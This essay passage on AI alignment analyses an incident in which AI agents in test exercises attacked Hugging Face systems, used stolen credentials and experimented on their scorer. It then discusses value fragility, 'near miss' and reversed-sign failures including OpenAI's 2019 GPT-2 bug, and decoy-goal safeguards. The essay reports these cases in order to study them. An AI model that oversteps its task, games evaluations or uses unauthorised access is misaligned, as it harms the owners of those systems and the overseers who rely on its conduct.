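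Much of this fits the instrumental argument. Like the AI with ten paperclips, the agents had what they had been asked for and wanted to make sure it would count. Most were interested in more access and infrastructure. One agent considered a risky experiment on the scorer but dropped the idea because it put the chance of harming its own result above 10% and the chance of helping below 5%. Another had sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the exercises' target programs. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as the argument predicts when a means no longer serves an agent's goal.

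Other behaviour fits this explanation less well. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and only hoped to find something interesting. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others. In one case, the agent authorising an experiment asked the volunteer to accept "permadeath". Some volunteers reasoned that they had already lost their own chance, which makes their sacrifice less surprising, but they still weren't simply trying to survive and maximise their own scores.

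A simpler explanation is that training made the agents persistent at passing tests and willing to work together, and that they joined in because others were already attacking. OpenAI describes the model behind about 95% of them as highly persistent. One researcher told the investigators that agents had in some cases learned to collaborate during training. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so it can't rule this explanation out.

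Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the exercises in a sealed environment and convincing some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Those agents should submit their flags and stop if the attack was a means to passing, but many should keep looking for ways in if it was mostly habit and imitation.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. Whichever explanation is right, the incident is good evidence that a narrow task doesn't by itself keep an AI's actions narrow. It doesn't show what an AI with a single final goal would do, because nothing suggests that these agents had one.

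The few agents that held back did so for reasons unrelated to their scores. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because that would have meant manipulating a real person. Agents that cared only about passing would have had no reason to hold back unless it improved their chances.

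## What follows when a target is narrowly missed

A few of OpenAI's agents held back at Hugging Face for what looked like ethical reasons, which may be a reason to give an AI human values as well as a task. But its makers would probably get those values slightly wrong. The result could be a *near miss*, an outcome in which the AI pursues something close to the target but wrong in a way that matters. How much harm a small mistake does depends on the target. If designers want an AI to make diamonds and it makes sapphires instead, people are no worse off, because an AI making diamonds would have killed them too. If they want it to serve human values, a small mistake could lead to a slightly disappointing future, an empty one or something worse than extinction.

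### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals come, in detail, from human morality. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants the right feelings, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped its friends without doing either.
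- A mind that doesn't value conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this one is possible.

Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission from an AI's goal would destroy most of the future's worth, though he doesn't think this is true of every value. His shortlist in *In Praise of Boredom* is sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

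Strong optimization greatly increases the harm done by leaving something out of a goal. Suppose the best experience scores 10 and thousands of others score 9.99. A mind that dislikes repetition will move between them, but one that doesn't mind it will always choose the best. It will lose all variety for a gain of about 0.1%, because each of the others scores 0.01 less.

How much a narrow miss matters depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1, and the AI achieves nine of them perfectly and the tenth not at all. The future is worth 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but 0 if its value is their product. Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the product rule for at least some values. That is easy to believe about consciousness, since a joy that nobody feels isn't worth much. It is less obvious for boredom, because someone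 could reasonably think that a trillion repeats of a wonderful day would be worth a great deal.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. A maximizer, he says, would explore only while exploring was useful, and would then repeat the best thing it had found over and over. He thinks that wanting novelty for its own sake is an accident of human evolution.

### Whether the argument also applies between people

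In an essay on how far people can trust one another's values, Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are of a very specific kind. Each removes a value completely. An AI that cared about novelty 10% less than people do would also have slightly different values, but the examples don't show that the future it created would be worthless.

The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has seen is *extremal Goodhart*. The AI's values and human values may agree about familiar situations. But a superintelligence searches a much larger set of possible futures, most of them unlike anything people have seen, and the two sets of values may be unrelated there. The future the AI likes best would then be no better, by human standards, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to anybody. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument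 airtight. It would need a much fuller explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

The argument applies to people as well as to AI. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that utilitarians and religious believers agree about ordinary cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but that their views diverge when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the religious view leads to people singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of something wonderful, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right, their ideal future would be worthless to him, and most people's ideal futures may be as worthless to one another as a paperclip maximizer's is to everyone. By the same reasoning, you couldn't trust yourself with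 the future after reading a book that changed your values a little.

Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. A defender could reply that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that hypothesis "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". If the differences between people's values aren't fatal, the argument must be weaker than it sounds, and an AI that learned its values from people might be close enough too.

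He also suspects that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent in charge of everything. People have never all had the same values, and they can live together partly because checks and balances stop anyone from becoming a dictator. But having many AIs wouldn't be enough if all of them had goals unrelated to people, such as making staples or thumbtacks. Someone who cares about people would still need enough power to protect them.

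Despite these doubts, Carlsmith is willing to accept a version of the claim in his essay on strange AI motives. He grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to humans, unless the AI also gives real weight to something that is exactly right. This is one reason he prefers AIs that follow instructions, an approach he expects to tolerate more error.

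People may well hit a narrow target if they are aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them. The comparison is fair, but engineers could try again after an early aeroplane crashed, and developers of highly capable AI might not get a second attempt.

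### Errors that lead somewhere worse

If value is fragile, an AI that narrowly misses human values may leave a future as worthless as the one a diamond maximizer would leave. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that such an AI could leave a much worse future. A paperclip maximizer has no special interest in creatures that can feel, but an AI that almost shares human values may create huge numbers of them and get something wrong.

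In the simplest example, *SignFlip*, an AI's makers give it a perfect description of human values, V, and tell it to maximize V. A cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake turns V into −V. The AI then tries to bring about the worst future it can by human standards, and the more accurately V describes human values, the worse that future is. The same error would make a diamond maximizer try to get rid of diamonds. It might kill everyone in the process, but it would have no reason to try to make anyone suffer.

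People make errors of this kind in ordinary life. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email about his account's security was real. A gibberish reply would have done no harm, but a staffer answered that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into the account. The staffer says he meant to type "illegitimate".

In Tomasik's other example, *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or worse. With the same resources, this AI would cause much less suffering than the one in SignFlip, because it isn't trying to cause any, whereas a reversed sign makes the SignFlip AI do so deliberately.

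A near miss could do more harm if the AI's goal covers animals as well as people. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik crudely estimates that an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. If a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person, then on this estimate a universe of miserable cows would be worse than one of miserable people. An AI that had learned to care about cows would be more likely to create such a universe.

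Tomasik also explains why a near miss is most dangerous for people who want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that cares about preventing suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the reverse goal would produce the full amount. If the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million, the risk outweighs the benefit. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled view on whether an AI's concern about suffering does harm overall.

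The outcome that an AI's goal ranks lowest could come about even if the goal's sign never flips inside the AI. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that if the AI gives in to threats, the most effective threat is to bring about that outcome. Another powerful agent would then have a reason to prepare it.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

Something like SignFlip has happened on a small scale. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training versions of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. As they describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became GPT-2's reward. In simplified form, the training aimed for a high value of

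reward − β × (drift from the original model's language)

where β sets the size of a penalty that keeps the text natural.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English while it was optimised for the continuations that people would like least. The instructions had told people to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive, and the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

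According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let anyone judging the text stop the training.

The episode shows that a sign error can get through a leading company's checks and produce fluent, maximally bad output instead of nonsense. It also shows how a description of what to avoid can become the system's goal. But "bad" here meant a low score from a model of people's taste in stories, which is far from a full account of human values. GPT-2 also could not act on the world or stop anyone from switching it off.

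In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the episode, one participant expected people to notice early if a powerful AI had a reversed goal. An AI that started out knowing nothing would probably fail to learn at all, as had happened when the participant made the same mistake. Even if it did learn, people would see it misbehaving long before it was clever enough to hide this. The participant worried more about an AI that already knew a great deal when somebody gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

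The assumption that an AI starts out knowing nothing fits current practice poorly, because developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text before rewarding them for particular behaviour. A modern model with a reversed reward would probably still say something appalling early on, and someone would probably notice, but this is less certain if the model already understands what its trainers are looking for.

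### How unlikely a cruel near miss would have to be

A simple calculation shows when human values are worth the risk. All its figures are invented. Success is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a cruel near miss, in which great numbers of beings suffer, is worth −1,000. Aiming at human values succeeds with probability *s*, leads to a cruel near miss with probability *c*, and otherwise kills everyone:

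expected value = 100*s* − 1,000*c*

A diamond maximizer is certain to kill everyone, so it scores 0. If *s* is 30%, aiming at human values scores 30 − 1,000*c*, which is above 0 only if *c* is below 3%. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Human values are the better target if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The chance of success is 10% | 1% |
| The chance of success is 60% | 6% |
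| Success is worth 50 | 1.5% |
| A cruel near miss is worth −100 | 30% |
| A cruel near miss is worth −1,000,000 | 0.003% |
| There is also a 20% chance of a flawed but decent future worth 50 | 4% |
| The alternative target is worth −10 | 4% |
| The alternative target is worth 20 | 1% |

The last row is probably the most useful, because nobody would choose certain extinction. The real alternative might be an AI with a limited job that would give people a 20% chance of a good future and no risk of cruelty. Aiming at human values straight away would then have to be much safer to be worthwhile.

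People disagree about every number. Someone who thinks that agony and bliss are exact opposites could put the worst possible future at −100, as far below zero as the best is above it. Those who give priority to preventing suffering would put it much lower. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* questions the value of success, arguing that an AI aligned with society's present values could lock in their flaws. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay might leave out the decent but flawed future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against focusing only on preventing extinction and similar catastrophes, a focus it says would be justified if likely futures were all either extremely good or nearly worthless.

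Tomasik himself doubts that 0 is the right figure for the diamond maximizer. He says a paperclip maximizer might simulate people and animals in unbearable pain if the computation was useful, and nothing in its goal would stop it. An AI that nearly shared human values might at least avoid causing the worst agonies. He doesn't think it is obvious which would cause more suffering.

The chance of a cruel near miss is the hardest number to estimate. In the discussion of OpenAI's bug, the participant who expected early warning saw a less than one in a million chance that a reversed, initially ignorant AI would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another participant estimated the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of bug at about 1 in 30,000, down from 1 in 3,000 before hearing the argument. Both estimates are far below 3%. With a 30% chance of success, a risk of 1 in 30,000 would be decisive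 only if the near miss was worth less than −900,000. But someone else in the discussion thought even that risk was far too high, because the outcome would be almost infinitely bad.

These estimates cover only reversed signs, and nobody in the discussion estimated the probability of errors like MisconfiguredMinds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. That would put the probability well above 1 in 30,000, but it includes suffering unrelated to near misses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* notes that research on such risks began only recently.

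The chances of success and of a cruel near miss also change together. Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve that starts at zero, when nobody tries to give AI human values, rises as people begin to get close, and returns to zero if they succeed perfectly. The table uses more invented figures to show what this could mean.

| State of alignment research | *s* | *c* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
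| Early | 1% | 0% | 1 |
| Partial | 30% | 4% | −10 |
| Advanced | 90% | 0.5% | 85 |

On these figures, progress in alignment makes outcomes worse at first and better later. Nobody knows whether real research has passed the worst point, so Tomasik recommends work aimed specifically at preventing near misses, rather than simply more or less alignment research.

### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

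Some precautions take little effort. Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory, routine checks, and independent teams that each write down the AI's goal so that others can compare the versions. One participant in the discussion of OpenAI's bug thought an extra hour of reading the code could have prevented it. These measures would help against reversed signs, but comparing versions would not reveal a mistaken idea of a happy mind that every team shared.

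Arbital recommends that designers stay far from the worst outcomes as well as guard against errors. It defines a *hyperexistential risk* as a risk of something worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe being filled with paperclips. An AI's design should be so different from any design that would produce such an outcome that no simple error could turn one into the other. Designers can't keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so there is some hope that they are easier to stay away from.

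One appealing safeguard is to give the AI a goal with a decoy, U = V + W, where V is the intended goal and W is the decoy. Under W, the worst possible event, worse than any torture, is the appearance of a particular meaningless code on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with paper bearing the code, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. The decoy also diverts threats, because anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten to print the code rather than to torture people.

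However, an intelligent AI would notice that the only reason anyone has to print the code is that its own goal forbids it. It could best prevent the printing by removing W from its goal, which would also remove the decoy. Arbital suggests choosing an event that would happen now and then anyway, and giving it just enough weight that the AI makes a small effort to prevent it.

Its preferred solution is to leave full human values out of early systems. An AI with a limited task would avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it wouldn't need to be told which were worst. If the sign of its goal flipped, nothing in that goal would direct it towards torture. This rules out telling an early AI to learn everything that people value. If people train it with examples, they should give the same label to "dead" and "worse than dead", so that it learns to avoid both without learning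 to tell them apart.

Readers of the article raised two problems. First, an AI that can't tell death from something worse won't care which it chooses, and it might refuse to let a patient in agony die. Second, it is hard to see how an AI could learn what people like without learning what they dislike, because valuing something means preferring it to something else.

Labels can also produce a ranking among texts that were labelled equally. If people only choose the best of four texts, as in the OpenAI experiment, the other three get the same label each time. But a kind of text that always loses will end up with a lower score than one that sometimes wins.

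The proposal is harder to carry out with language models, because the human writing they learn from describes cruelty as well as kindness. Developers could remove the descriptions of suffering, but these appear throughout history, medicine, law and fiction, and a model trained without them would probably be much worse at understanding people.

A weaker form of separation is still possible, because Arbital is mainly concerned with what the AI's goal contains, and a model can know what torture is without its goal mentioning it. But a small change may be enough to move a concept from the model's knowledge into its goal. If a few bits are enough to specify kindness as the goal, the same is true of cruelty. Nadaf's experiment, in which adding "reckless" directions to a model's activity made it misbehave without any further training, suggests that the change can be simple.

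An AI with diamonds as its only goal would still pose this risk if developers built it from a language model. It would have learned what people fear most, and could use that to threaten anyone who got in its way.
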